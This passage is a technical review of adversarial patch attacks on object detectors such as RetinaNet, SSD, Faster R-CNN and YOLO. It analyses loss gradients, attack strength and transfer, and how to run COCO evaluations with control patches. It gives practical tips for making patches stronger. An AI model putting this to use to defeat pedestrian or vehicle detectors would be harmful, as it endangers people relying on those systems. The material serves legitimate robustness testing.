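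### RetinaNet: the focal loss and the attacker's gradient

RetinaNet uses nearly all of its roughly 100,000 anchors and controls the background through their weights:

L = (1/N) [ Σ −α_t (1 − p_t)^γ log p_t + Σ_objects smoothL1(t − t*) ]

Here N is the number of anchors assigned to objects, and γ is 2 in the standard setting. The factor α_t is 0.25 for objects and 0.75 for background. To see what this does to an attack, one can differentiate the class loss with respect to the network's raw score. Leaving α_t aside, the size of the gradient is

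cross-entropy: 1 − p_t

focal loss: (1 − p_t)^γ · (1 − p_t − γ p_t log p_t)

| p_t | Cross-entropy gradient | Focal gradient, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000003 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

An object detected with a probability of 0.5 affects the update five times as strongly as one detected with 0.9 under cross-entropy, and about 100 times as strongly under the focal loss. To lower mAP, the attacker has to suppress the confident correct detections, but these contribute almost no gradient under the focal loss. Much of the patch's pattern will therefore serve to hide objects that RetinaNet barely detected anyway. Their gradient is even larger once they are hidden, so the optimiser keeps lowering their scores.

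The sign step from the previous section doesn't remove the problem, because the objects' shares in each pixel's gradient still decide its sign.

The weighting also suppresses easy background anchors. If 100,000 of them each have a p_t of 0.99, their gradients add up to 1,000 under cross-entropy but only 0.3 under the focal loss, about as much as one object with a p_t of 0.5. This keeps the attack focused on the objects, but makes it slow to create false detections where the detector confidently predicts background.

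An attacker doesn't have to use the detector's training loss. Setting focal loss's γ to 0 in the attack restores the cross-entropy gradient, and penalising the raw scores instead avoids the issue. If a patch optimised on RetinaNet's own loss fails, the tester should try one of these before attributing the failure to the architecture.

Some evidence suggests that the focal loss gives little protection. FCOS, an anchor-free one-stage detector, also trains with it. When Li, Chen and Hu raised only the class loss of an ordinary FCOS, its mAP50 on COCO fell from 60.9 to 1.4. However, they used faint noise over the whole image, which makes the attack easier than with a background patch because the noise can change the objects' own pixels. A direct test would optimise two patches on the same RetinaNet, one with γ = 2 in the focal loss and one with γ = 0.

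### Raising one kind of error at a time

The best evidence on how these differences affect a localised attack comes from Li, Bian and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*. They attacked five versions of Faster R-CNN and eight one-stage detectors, including two versions of SSD but not RetinaNet, on 2,000 images from the COCO 2014 validation set. Their "patches" are faint changes added to the pixels in small regions of the background. They don't replace those pixels, so the attack lies between noise and a true adversarial patch.

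Each image had its own attack, with three regions for every group of neighbouring objects. Each region started at about a fifth of the object's size and could grow during optimisation. Its initial distance from the objects had to be at least a fifth of the largest object's longest side. The attack on Faster R-CNN targeted only the first stage.

Their loss has three parts. One lowers the scores of correct detections, one shifts the boxes, and one raises the scores of false objects near the altered regions. The table gives the average fall in mAP50 for each part, calculated from their results.

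| Part of the loss | Faster R-CNN, five versions | Eight one-stage detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Lower correct scores | 33% | 24% |
| Shift boxes | 30% | 30% |
| Raise false objects | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 41% | 43% |

The paper gives the combined relative fall as about 42% for both groups. Average mAP50 fell by 25.6 percentage points for Faster R-CNN, from 61.8 to 36.3, and by 21.3 points for the one-stage detectors, from 49.1 to 27.8. Random noise of the same strength in the same regions lowered mAP50 by at most 1.8 points on any detector.

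False objects did about twice as much damage to the one-stage detectors, SSD and RetinaNet, as to Faster R-CNN. Their designs would suggest this, because a high-scoring false box in a one-stage detector is already a false detection, while Faster R-CNN's second stage can still classify a false proposal as background.

Shifting the boxes caused an average relative fall of 30% for both two-stage and one-stage detectors at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and about 40% for both at 0.7. Li, Bian and colleagues write that shifting is less effective against two-stage detectors because the second stage corrects the boxes, but these averages don't show that difference. Shifting did, however, do less damage than lowering the scores on Faster R-CNN and more on the one-stage detectors, which fits their explanation.

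The noise limits also differed between the two groups, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels for Faster R-CNN and 30 for the one-stage detectors, where a lower number means more noise. These limits allow typical changes of about 4.5 and 8 brightness levels out of 255, respectively. Faster R-CNN lost about the same share of its mAP to a weaker attack, so the similar totals don't show that the two designs are equally robust. The difference in limits could also account for some of the extra damage from false objects. It can't explain all the differences, because lowering the correct scores worked better on Faster R-CNN despite the tighter limit.

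The second stage can repair a shifted proposal only if its own box correction still works under the attack. When Li, Chen and Hu computed gradients through the whole detector, Faster R-CNN had no advantage. In their COCO tests on hardened detectors, noise that raised the box loss lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP50 by 8.8 points (from 49.3 to 40.5) and FCOS's by 2.2 points (from 46.6 to 44.4).

Both studies also suggest that adding terms to the loss doesn't always strengthen an attack. Li, Bian and colleagues found that an attack that both lowered scores and shifted boxes usually did about as much damage as one that did only one of these, or a little less than the better one. They suspect that the combined attack used up its noise allowance sooner. Li, Chen and Hu's hardened Faster R-CNN kept an mAP50 of 25.5 under an attack that raised only the class loss, but 29.3 under one that raised both losses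 with weights for class imbalance. A tester should therefore try the class loss alone as well as the full training loss.

### Distance from the objects

In a separate experiment on the five versions of Faster R-CNN, Li, Bian and colleagues moved the altered regions further from the objects, measuring distance as a share of the object's longest side. The attack did less damage as the distance grew, even though the regions stayed inside the theoretical receptive field. In their example, the detector missed a person when the regions were at a distance of 0.2, but gradually detected the person again as the distance increased to 0.6.

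With VGG-16, the attack also affected small objects more than large ones. When they divided the objects into four groups by size, it lowered mAP50 from 19.5 to 4.4 for the smallest objects, but only from 64.1 to 60.7 for the largest. They suggest that a window of fixed size takes in more of the surroundings around a small object. Results with different backbones support this explanation. On the largest objects, the attack removed 5% of the mAP50 with VGG-16, 9% with ResNet-50 and 40% with the much deeper ResNet-152, which has a far wider receptive field. These networks differ in more than depth, but a background patch that fails on large objects in one Faster R-CNN may well succeed in another.

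Objects that are close together share surroundings, so one altered region can affect several of them. The attack used 3 regions per object when the average distance between objects was 0.55 of the image's shorter side, and 1.22 when the distance was 0.09.

### No common patch test for all three

No published study appears to give the COCO mAP of Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet under the same untargeted patch attack. *APRICOT* (2019) tested patches on all three but reports how often the patches fooled the detectors, not their mAP. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) gives COCO mAP for Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet but leaves out SSD, and its attack uses noise computed for each image, not a patch.

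The closest patch test, in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, covers YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN. It puts a patch in the middle of each object and measures mAP on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.45. The paper gives no clean mAP, so readers can't calculate the drops, but it compares patches optimised on different pairs of detectors.

| Patch optimised on | mAP of SSD | mAP of Faster R-CNN |
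|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 21.00 | 33.87 |
| YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 32.08 | 29.27 |
| SSD and Faster R-CNN | 29.03 | 28.30 |

When the patch was fitted to YOLOv5 and one other detector, including SSD lowered SSD's score by 11 points, while including Faster R-CNN lowered Faster R-CNN's score by less than 5. Including SSD lowered its score much less when the other detector was Faster R-CNN instead of YOLOv5.

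In the same paper, leaving the class loss out of the attack weakened the patch on Faster R-CNN, raising mAP under attack from 29.27 to 34.23, but made it slightly stronger on SSD and YOLOv5. This would be expected if the classification in Faster R-CNN's second stage needs its own attack. However, leaving out the smoothing term weakened the patch on Faster R-CNN even more, raising mAP to 37.81. Smoothing has no obvious connection with the second stage, so the class-loss result is only weak evidence for this explanation.

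COCO results for all three detectors exist for whole-image noise. The attack in *Focused Adversarial Attacks* (Cilloni, Walter and Fleming, 2022) lowers only the class scores above a threshold t. Most scores fall below any reasonable threshold. On one example image, 99.98% of RetinaNet's eight million class scores were 0.05 or less. The paper groups RetinaNet with Faster R-CNN as a region-proposal detector, although RetinaNet has no proposal stage.

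One of their three detectors had a COCO mAP of 24.4 before the attack, which makes it almost certainly SSD300. Five steps of the focused attack, changing each pixel by at most 5 brightness levels, lowered the mAP to 7.6. Standard projected gradient descent with the same limit lowered it only to 16.8. These figures aren't a substitute for patch results, because the noise may change every pixel of every object.

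In the same study, the choice of attack changed how robust SSD300 appeared relative to Faster R-CNN. Cilloni and colleagues used a threshold of t = 0.5 for all three detectors on COCO. On PASCAL VOC they kept 0.5 for Faster R-CNN but used 0.1 for SSD300, because often none of SSD300's scores exceed 0.5 and the gradient is then zero. The five-step attack removed 93% of the mAP of both detectors. FGSM, a simple one-step attack, had removed 18% of SSD300's mAP and 45% of Faster R-CNN's, so SSD300 would have seemed far more robust if judged by FGSM alone.

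The published experiments can't be used to rank the three detectors under patch attack, because they differ in the kind of attack, the noise limit, the resolution or the metric. Any of these differences can change the mAP by more than the architecture does.

### Backbone or detection head?

Wu, Dai and Xia's thin patches succeeded less often on Faster R-CNN than on YOLOv4, which fits the common view that two-stage detectors are harder to attack. The researchers attribute this to Faster R-CNN's smaller receptive field and its second stage, which pools features over a whole region. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeat the receptive-field explanation for the same two detectors in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*. But the detectors also differ in backbone and training, so comparing them as complete systems can't show which difference is responsible.

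Li, Chen and Hu varied the backbone and the detection-specific layers, often called the head, separately. They combined two backbones with heads from Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector. The table gives mAP50 on COCO for hardened detectors, without noise and with noise that raises the class loss.

| Head | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, attacked | ConvNeXt-T, clean | ConvNeXt-T, attacked |
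|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 49.3 | 25.5 | 55.4 | 32.4 |
| FCOS | 46.6 | 25.2 | 53.8 | 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 49.1 | 27.7 | 52.0 | 32.0 |

On the same backbone, mAP50 under attack differs by at most 2.5 points between heads, while the newer backbone adds 4.3 to 6.9 points. Li, Chen and Hu conclude that the backbone matters more than the head. The evidence for this is weaker in relative terms, because the newer backbone also raises the clean score. With ResNet-50, the three detectors keep 52% to 56% of their clean mAP50 under attack. The newer backbone raises this share by 5 to 7 percentage points, which isn't much more than the difference between heads. All six detectors had been trained to resist noise, so the result may not hold for ordinary detectors or for patches.

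In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), images optimised against a Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 also lowered the mAP of Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model with the same backbone, from 19.8 to 1.5. This fits the explanation that a shared backbone helps attacks transfer, but Mask R-CNN extends Faster R-CNN and also shares most of its head. *AdvSerial* (2026) instead attributes the low success of YOLO patches on Faster R-CNN (3.81% to 29.90%) to differences in detection heads and training objectives. It compares complete detectors, so its results don't separate the effect of the head from that of the backbone either.

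Some newer detectors lack the parts that these attacks exploit. YOLOv10, for example, has no objectness score, and DETR and related transformers need neither preset anchors nor non-maximum suppression. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) attacks eight of these transformers through the attention map, which controls how much each part of the image influences the others. The attack aims to make that map collapse, which makes the detections collapse too.

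## Running the COCO evaluation and separating the patch's pattern from mere covering

After optimising a patch, the tester freezes its pixels and measures its effect on new images. This takes at least three runs of the same detector: one without a patch, one with the optimised patch, and one with a control patch. A control patch is a grey, white, black or random patch of the same size in the same place. The drop in mAP then splits into two parts:

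mAP_clean − mAP_patch = (mAP_clean − mAP_control) + (mAP_control − mAP_patch)

The first bracket is the loss from covering pixels, and the second is the contribution of the pattern. The loss from covering is often close to zero for a small patch in the corner, as it was in the blindness attacks of Saha and colleagues, but it can exceed the pattern's contribution when patches are pasted onto the objects.

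### The procedure

1. Run the detector on the unpatched validation images and compare its mAP with the published figure for the same weights.
2. Choose test images that the optimiser never used, and fix the position, size and rotation of the patch on each one.
3. Paste in the optimised patch, run the detector and save its boxes.
4. Repeat this with each control patch in exactly the same places.
5. Score every run against the original annotations with the standard COCO code, using the same confidence threshold and the same limit on boxes per image.

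If the clean mAP is several points away from the published figure, something is probably wrong with the setup, such as the input size, the order of the colour channels or the class numbers. COCO's class numbers run up to 90 with gaps, and some detectors keep these numbers while others count the 80 classes consecutively. The code for *T-SEA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which tests patches on eight detectors, has a separate configuration file for each numbering. With the wrong file, many correct boxes would get the wrong class, and mAP would collapse even without a patch.

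COCO training and test images can easily overlap by mistake, because the 2014 and 2017 releases divide the same photographs differently. Most of the 2014 validation set is in the 2017 training set, so a patch optimised on the 2017 training images and tested on the 2014 validation images would be tested largely on photographs it was fitted to. The tester also needs a third set of images for choosing between step sizes, losses or random restarts, because a patch picked for its score on the test images will look slightly stronger than it is.

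Testing a patch on new images can still overstate its effect if they come from the same collection as the training images. Huang and colleagues optimised their patches on 614 INRIA photographs of pedestrians and tested them on 288 others. The patch made for YOLOv5 reduced that detector's mAP to 1.37% on the INRIA test photographs, but only to 37.28% on 1,684 COCO photographs containing people. To find out how far COCO mAP can fall, a tester should therefore optimise the patch on COCO's training images.

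Bayer and colleagues, for example, use a fixed placement rule. They put a patch on each annotated person with a probability of one half, and with the same probability add another copy at a random position in the image. A fixed random seed makes these choices identical in every run, so two evaluations differ only in the content of the patches. Deriving the seed from each image's ID is safer than setting it once at the start, because software that loads images in parallel may process them in a different order each time. Repeating the evaluation with a few other seeds shows how much the result depends on chance placement.

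Only about half the people in that test carry a patch, so the drop in average precision is smaller than it would be if everyone did. The probability of placing a patch is as important to report as the patch's size.

The evaluation can use different transformations from those used in training. MohajerAnsari and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it works on the untransformed image, and they record its average effect over random transformations separately. It is useful to report mAP separately for these two cases as well, since a patch that lowers mAP a lot on average over many rotations may lower it less when upright, or the other way round.

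### Objects hidden under the patch

A patch in a fixed position sometimes covers an object completely. In one example from Pavlitskaya and colleagues, the patch covers an entire cyclist and the detector misses the cyclist, as it would have if the patch were a black square.

The simplest policy is to keep the annotations for objects the patch hides and use the control run to account for the loss. Suppose 10 of the 200 cups in the test set lie entirely under the patch. Unless the detector predicts boxes for them anyway, recall for cups can't exceed 95%, whatever the patch's pattern. The control patch hides the same 10 cups, so their loss cancels when the tester subtracts the mAP with the adversarial patch from the mAP with the control patch.

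Deleting the annotations of hidden objects is riskier. If the tester deletes them only for the patched run, the clean and patched scores refer to different sets of objects. If the detector infers a hidden cup from the saucer sticking out, its correct guess also becomes a false positive. The COCO code can instead ignore such objects, as it does with crowd regions, so that finding or missing them doesn't affect the score. A second score that ignores the same objects in all three runs shows how the patch affects the objects that remain visible.

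Limiting a patch's size relative to the object it is placed on largely prevents it from hiding that object. Bayer and colleagues set the patch's side to half the shorter side of the person's bounding box, so it covers at most a quarter of the box. They also placed extra copies at random positions, and these could still hide a small person completely.

### Human annotations or the detector's own boxes

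In papers on patch attacks, "ground truth" can mean either COCO's human annotations or the detector's own predictions on the clean images. Bayer and colleagues use the annotations, against which their unpatched YOLOv10 detector has an average precision of 59% for people. Huang and colleagues use the predictions, so every detector starts at 100%. They took this convention from Thys and colleagues and from a later paper on natural-looking patches.

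Suppose a test set contains 100 people. The detector finds 60 of them and also reports 10 false positives, all with lower confidence than the correct boxes. A patch then makes the detector miss 30 of the 60 but doesn't change the false positives.

| Ground truth | AP without the patch | AP with the patch | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotations | about 60% | about 30% | 30 points, 50% |
| Detector's own boxes | 100% | about 57% | 43 points, 43% |

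Both rows use the same detector and the same attack. With the detector's own boxes as ground truth, there are 70 "people" to find, and the detector still finds 40 of them under the attack. The absolute drop is larger because the score starts higher. The relative drop is smaller because 10 of those 40 are false detections that remain under the attack and count as correct.

Scoring against the detector's own boxes requires no annotations and directly measures how much the patch changes the output. But it can't distinguish a useful change from a harmful one. If the patch removes a false detection, the score falls, and if the detector finds a person it had missed before, the new box counts as an error.

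Scoring each detector against its own predictions on clean images makes comparisons between detectors less fair, because each is tested only on the objects it found. SSD finds few small objects, so its test is easier than that of a detector that finds more of them. Scoring every detector against the same human annotations avoids this problem.

The evaluation command in Huang and colleagues' repository reads the correct boxes from files that the download page calls "generated labels". Anyone who reuses these files should find out which detector generated them, because a different detector won't score 100% against them even without a patch.

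Figures from the two conventions often appear side by side. In a table of earlier attacks, MohajerAnsari and colleagues list a fall from 100% to 25.5% for the patch of Thys and colleagues and from 65.70% to 0.00% for DPatch. The first starts at 100% only because the detector's own output served as the ground truth.

### What the control patches show

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* introduces the AdvAD attack and gives control results on COCO for three detectors. The figures are mAP in per cent at the paper's IoU threshold of 0.45. The last three rows are calculated from the others.

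| Patch | YOLOv5 | SSD | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 58.89 | 56.89 | 46.95 |
| Random noise | 60.10 | 56.19 | 52.53 |
| White | 53.75 | 52.07 | 45.61 |
| AdvAD | 23.61 | 32.08 | 29.27 |
| Pattern's contribution, compared with grey | 35.3 | 24.8 | 17.7 |
| Compared with random noise | 36.5 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| Compared with white | 30.1 | 20.0 | 16.3 |

The pattern harmed SSD more than Faster R-CNN. Compared with a grey patch, it removed 24.8 points of mAP from SSD and 17.7 from Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN still has the lower mAP in the AdvAD row because it already scores lower with a plain grey square on every object.

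Even this comparison depends on the control. When the control is random noise, the pattern's contribution is nearly the same for both detectors, because noise lowers Faster R-CNN's mAP less than grey does. A tester should run several controls and report all of them. The control with the lowest mAP, here white, gives the most cautious estimate of what the pattern adds.

The paper defines the strength of an attack as the drop in mAP from clean to patched images, but it gives no clean mAP. It also doesn't state whose boxes serve as ground truth. It cites T-SEA for its metric, and the scores suggest that it also follows T-SEA in using the detector's own boxes. In the original SSD paper, the larger version of SSD has an mAP50 of 46.5% on unpatched COCO images. The SSD in the AdvAD test scores 56.89% with a grey square on every object, which is hard to explain with human annotations unless the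 test images were unusually easy. The test's slightly looser IoU threshold is unlikely to account for the 10-point gap.

If the clean score was 100%, the grey patch alone lowered SSD's score by 43 points and Faster R-CNN's by 53. Covering would then account for 63% of the total drop for SSD and 75% for Faster R-CNN.

The threshold of 0.45 is a smaller problem, but it means that these figures aren't mAP50 and that the test is slightly less sensitive to displaced boxes. A box 100 pixels wide can shift sideways by nearly 38 pixels and still count as correct, compared with 33 at a threshold of 0.50.

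Controls matter most for weak attacks. Huang and colleagues optimised several patches on YOLOv2, then tested them on other detectors using INRIA photographs. Faster R-CNN scored 100% without a patch, 60.35% with a white patch and 55.19% with the invisibility-cloak patch of Wu, Lim and colleagues. A white patch of the same size therefore accounts for about 40 of the cloak patch's 45-point drop. The T-SEA patch reduced the same detector's score to 16.38%, so its pattern added about 44 points to the drop caused by the white patch.

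Bayer and colleagues separate the pattern's effect from that of covering by measuring each attack from the score the same detector gets with plain grey patches. They run the evaluation with 11 shades of grey, and the results vary by less than 1 point. On average, the grey patches lower the ordinary, unhardened detector's average precision for people from 59% to 52%. In their simplest experiment, which combines patches and detectors from successive rounds of attack and hardening, the adversarial patches lowered average precision by a further 10 points on average and by 16 at most. Measuring from the clean score would have added 6 or 7 points to each drop, depending on the detector, and wrongly attributed those points to the pattern.

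A plain control doesn't rule out every other explanation, because an optimised patch usually has bright colours and sharp edges that might disrupt detection even without an optimised arrangement. Shuffling the patch's pixels keeps its colours but destroys their arrangement, while rotating the patch by 180 degrees keeps both its colours and its local texture. If the patch was optimised only for the upright position and works equally well upside down, its effect probably comes more from general texture than from the exact pattern.

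### A black square that did nearly as much damage

Pavlitskaya and colleagues tested a black square alongside universal patches on YOLOv3. The results suggest that the patches' pattern hardly mattered, at least as measured by mAP.

| | No patch | Black square | Conventional optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 43.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| AP, person | 80.3 | 55.2 | 28.4 |
| AP, bicycle | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
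| AP, car | 7.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

The black square lowered mAP by 39.6 points, 98% of the 40.4-point drop caused by the optimised patch. One of the natural-looking patches in the same test, made to resemble a daisy, left mAP at 4.4%, slightly higher than the black square did. For the person class, though, the black square lowered average precision by 25.1 points and the optimised pattern lowered it by a further 26.8, so covering explains only about half of the drop.

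The mAP row is difficult to reconcile with the others. The three classes average 30.1% without a patch and 19.4% with the black square, so mAP must include other classes. If people score 55.2%, the mean can be as low as 4.2% only if it covers at least 14 classes. The remaining classes must then average about 45% or more without a patch and less than 4.2% with the black square. It would be strange for one square to wipe out almost every other class while the person class keeps more than two thirds of its average precision.

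The small test set may be part of the explanation. Its 45 photographs were chosen because they contain people, cars or bicycles, so other classes may have only one or two objects each. If the fixed square lies on the only dog, the average precision for dogs can fall to zero. The clean and patched means might also cover different sets of classes, but the published figures don't show whether either factor contributed.

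The study's clean scores, an average precision of 2.2% for bicycles and 7.9% for cars, are far too low for a working YOLOv3. When Lee and Kolter ran the same type of detector on the whole validation set, its worst class at the lowest confidence threshold was hair driers, at 10.23%. Comparing the clean scores with published ones would have revealed the discrepancy before the attack began. The study is good evidence that a black square can lower mAP a great deal in a small test, but weak evidence about how much a patch's pattern normally adds to the effect of covering.

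### The confidence threshold

Detection software usually discards boxes below a chosen confidence threshold before the evaluation code receives them. Raising this threshold can remove correct boxes, which lowers recall and therefore mAP. Lee and Kolter reported the following mAP50 for their clipped patch at three thresholds.

| Confidence threshold | No patch | With the patch | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
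|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 13.8 | 41.6 points | 75% |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 10.4 | 39.9 points | 79% |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 7.2 | 33.7 points | 82% |

The patch is the same in every row, but it causes the largest absolute drop at a confidence threshold of 0.001 and the largest relative drop at 0.5. Raising the threshold from 0.001 to 0.5 removes 26% of the clean mAP and 48% of the patched mAP. This would be expected if the patch lowers the confidence of correct boxes, since more of them then fall below a strict threshold. The clean mAP also falls by 14.5 points, which leaves less mAP for the patch to remove. DPatch follows the same pattern, with its absolute drop shrinking from 15.8 to 14.1 points while its relative drop grows from 29% to 34%.

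The clean and patched scores need to be measured at the same confidence threshold. Lee and Kolter's summary reports a fall from 55.4 to single digits, but the clean score was measured at a threshold of 0.001 and the patched score, 7.2, at 0.5. Changing the threshold accounts for 14.5 points of that 48.2-point drop.

For COCO mAP, a very low confidence threshold is better because it keeps nearly the whole ranked list of detections. A score at a threshold of 0.5 is also useful, since that was the default for real-time detection in the software Lee and Kolter used. At that threshold, a patch can't lower the detector's average precision for some classes, such as toasters, because it was already 0 without a patch.

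### Recalculating a published mAP

Many papers print the average precision of every class beside the mean, which lets readers catch inconsistencies like the one in DPatch (Liu et al.). DPatch reports that its untargeted patch reduced YOLO's mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007 from 65.70% to 0.00%, and it repeats the zero in the text and in a later table. But of the 20 class values in the same row, seven are 9.10, four are 1.50, 1.30, 1.00 and 0.40, and the remaining nine are 0. They add up to 67.9, so the mean is 3.4%.

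Lee and Kolter quote an mAP of 3.4% for this experiment in their 2019 paper. Seven years later, MohajerAnsari and colleagues still give 0.00% in their comparison table. The error makes the untargeted patch appear to be the strongest of those tested on YOLO, when at 3.4% it is weaker than the targeted patch, which left 1.85%.

The repeated 9.10, printed as 9.09 in other rows, comes from the older PASCAL method, which averages the interpolated precision at only 11 recall values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

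Suppose a class has 200 objects, and the detector's most confident box is correct but its other boxes find no more objects. Recall is then 0.5%. With 11 recall values, the interpolated precision is 1 at a recall of 0 and 0 at the other ten, so AP is 1/11, or 9.09%. With COCO's 101 recall values, the same output scores 1/101, or 0.99%.

Other values in the DPatch tables fit the same explanation. If recall stays below 10% and the detector's best precision is one half, one third or one quarter, AP is 4.55%, 3.03% or 2.27%, and all three values appear in the results. In the untargeted YOLO row, the seven values of 9.10 make up 94% of the total, and as few as seven correct boxes could have produced them. If recall stayed below 1% in every class, COCO's 101-point method would give a mean of about 0.4% instead of 3.4%. The printed mAP of zero is therefore wrong under the 11-point method, though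 it may be close to what COCO's method would have given.

Differences of a few points near zero can thus come from the interpolation, so they are weak evidence of which of two strong patches is better. In the row for the "tv" patch on Faster R-CNN, three values of 9.09 account for nearly all of the remaining mAP. The row's printed mean is 0.98%, but its class values average 1.44%.

The paper also gives two different clean scores for Faster R-CNN. The score is 70.01% in the table of per-class values, which matches their average, and 75.10% in the later tables. The untargeted patch reduced the score to 2.90%, a drop of 67.1 points from the first figure or 72.2 from the second.

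## Testing the patch on unseen detectors and in print

An attacker who can't inspect a detector or send it thousands of queries has to make the patch on a surrogate and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the victim. To measure transfer, a tester runs the clean, patched and control evaluations on detectors that weren't used to make or choose the patch. If the tester makes ten patches on ten surrogates and reports only the one that does best on the victim, the victim was used to choose the patch, so the result overstates how well an attacker without access to the victim would do.

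### Why some patches transfer and others don't

Let g_s be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the patch's pixels, and g_v the same gradient for the victim. A small step of size α along g_s changes the victim's loss by about

ΔL_v ≈ α g_v · g_s = α |g_v| |g_s| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, the step works on both detectors. If they are perpendicular, it does nothing to the victim. A 40 × 40 colour patch has 4,800 values, and two random directions in that many dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.014. A patch therefore transfers only to the extent that the two detectors respond to its pixels in similar ways.

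Detectors often respond similarly because many share a backbone design, start from weights pretrained on the same photographs and train on COCO. Bayer and colleagues suggest similar internal activations as a possible reason for one of their results. They tested patches on 21 ordinary COCO-trained detectors, from YOLOv9 to YOLO12. In one set-up, patches made against detectors hardened over several rounds tended to do less damage to the ordinary detectors in later rounds, although second-round patches did more damage than first-round ones.

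A shared architecture doesn't guarantee transfer, however, because over thousands of iterations the optimiser also exploits quirks of the surrogate's particular weights. Winter and colleagues give an example with TOG, an attack that adds noise to the whole image. Its untargeted version cut the mAP of the YOLOv3 it was made on to 1.88%, but lowered that of another YOLOv3 implementation only from 75.84% to 59.47%.

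A difference in input size can also weaken an attack. Winter and colleagues tested AFOG, another noise attack, on DETR, a transformer-based detector. The mAP was 13.23% at the image size the attack had used, but 66.56% after they resized the attacked images to their original dimensions. A patch with coarse patterns should survive resizing better than faint noise, but a patch that relies on fine detail has the same weakness.

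### One patch on eight sets of weights

Wu, Lim and colleagues made patches to hide people and tested them on four detectors, two of them versions of Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. The C4 version proposes regions from a single feature map and the FPN version from a feature pyramid. They also retrained each detector from scratch, which shows whether a patch depends on one set of weights. The table gives the average precision for people, with a row for each set of weights and a column for each patch. The four adversarial patches were all made using the downloaded weights.

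| Tested on | C4 patch | FPN patch | YOLOv2 patch | YOLOv3 patch | Plain grey | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN C4 | 24.5 | 20.9 | 21.1 | 28.3 | 45.9 | 78.7 |
| Faster R-CNN C4, retrained | 24.5 | 21.1 | 19.0 | 28.9 | 49.6 | 78.7 |
| Faster R-CNN FPN | 31.4 | 23.5 | 21.5 | 31.5 | 50.0 | 82.2 |
| Faster R-CNN FPN, retrained | 31.4 | 19.6 | 21.4 | 27.2 | 50.8 | 82.1 |
| YOLOv2 | 37.9 | 22.6 | 10.7 | 20.0 | 48.0 | 63.6 |
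| YOLOv2, retrained | 42.6 | 12.9 | 7.5 | 15.9 | 47.1 | 62.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 57.6 | 40.2 | 18.1 | 17.8 | 65.6 | 81.6 |
| YOLOv3, retrained | 48.3 | 40.3 | 25.7 | 36.1 | 57.5 | 74.5 |

Three of the four patches transferred well to the retrained versions of their own detectors, although Wu and colleagues conclude that all of them did. The exception was the YOLOv3 patch, which left the original YOLOv3 with an average precision of 17.8% but the retrained one with 36.1%. Compared with the grey patch, its pattern lowered average precision by 47.8 points on the original detector and only 21.4 on the retrained one. The YOLOv2 patch lowered the retrained YOLOv3's average precision more than the YOLOv3 patch did.

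Transfer also depended heavily on direction. The YOLOv2 patch worked slightly better on both versions of Faster R-CNN than the patches made on them. In the other direction, the C4 patch lowered YOLOv3's score to 57.6%, only 8 points below its score with the grey patch. Testing only this pair would have suggested that patches hardly transfer between one-stage and two-stage detectors.

When a patch trained on another detector beats the white-box patch, the white-box attack hasn't found the worst case, and the tester has a reason to improve the optimisation. Wu and colleagues optimised their Faster R-CNN patches to lower the first stage's objectness scores. Attacking the second stage too might have produced a better patch. They trained the patches on images with a shorter side of 250 pixels, which they found made stronger patches than higher resolutions did, and tested them at 800 pixels.

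The patches also lowered the average precision for people on several detectors with other designs or backbones, including RetinaNet with ResNet-50, FCOS, and versions of Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN with larger backbones.

A separate test on PASCAL VOC shows how well a patch made for one class works on others. The means below are calculated from the 20 per-class results that Wu and colleagues report.

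| Patch | Mean AP over 20 classes | AP of the class it was made for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | – |
| Plain grey | 18.0 | – |
| Made to hide people | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Made to hide buses | 14.5 | 18.4 |
| Made to hide horses | 15.9 | 27.9 |

The patch made for people worked well on nearly every class, which Wu and colleagues suggest is because people appear alongside most other objects. But the grey patch alone removed 57 of the 75 points of AP. The horse patch removed only 2 more on average, and on horses themselves it did less damage than the grey patch, which left an AP of 22.7%. Without the grey patch for comparison, a fall from 75.4% to 15.9% would look like excellent transfer between classes.

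### From COCO to PASCAL VOC

The attacker may not have the victim's training images. Liu and colleagues trained an untargeted DPatch on COCO and tested it on detectors trained on PASCAL VOC.

| mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007 | Faster R-CNN | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 75.10 | 65.70 |
| DPatch trained on COCO | 28.00 | 24.34 |
| DPatch trained on VOC | 2.90 | 0.00 (3.4 when recalculated) |

The patch trained on COCO removed 63% of each detector's mAP. For Faster R-CNN, the absolute drop was 47.1 points, compared with 72.2 for the patch trained on VOC. The paper doesn't make clear whether the COCO patch was trained against a detector trained on COCO or against the VOC detector using COCO photographs. If the detector was trained on COCO, its weights changed as well as the images, so the smaller drop can't be attributed to the images alone.

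Changing the detector instead of the dataset didn't weaken the patch. A DPatch made on YOLO reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 1.72%, and one made on Faster R-CNN reduced YOLO's to 0.02%. In the same tables, patches made on the attacked detector itself all left a higher mAP, except for the "tv" patch on Faster R-CNN (0.98%) and the misprinted zero for YOLO.

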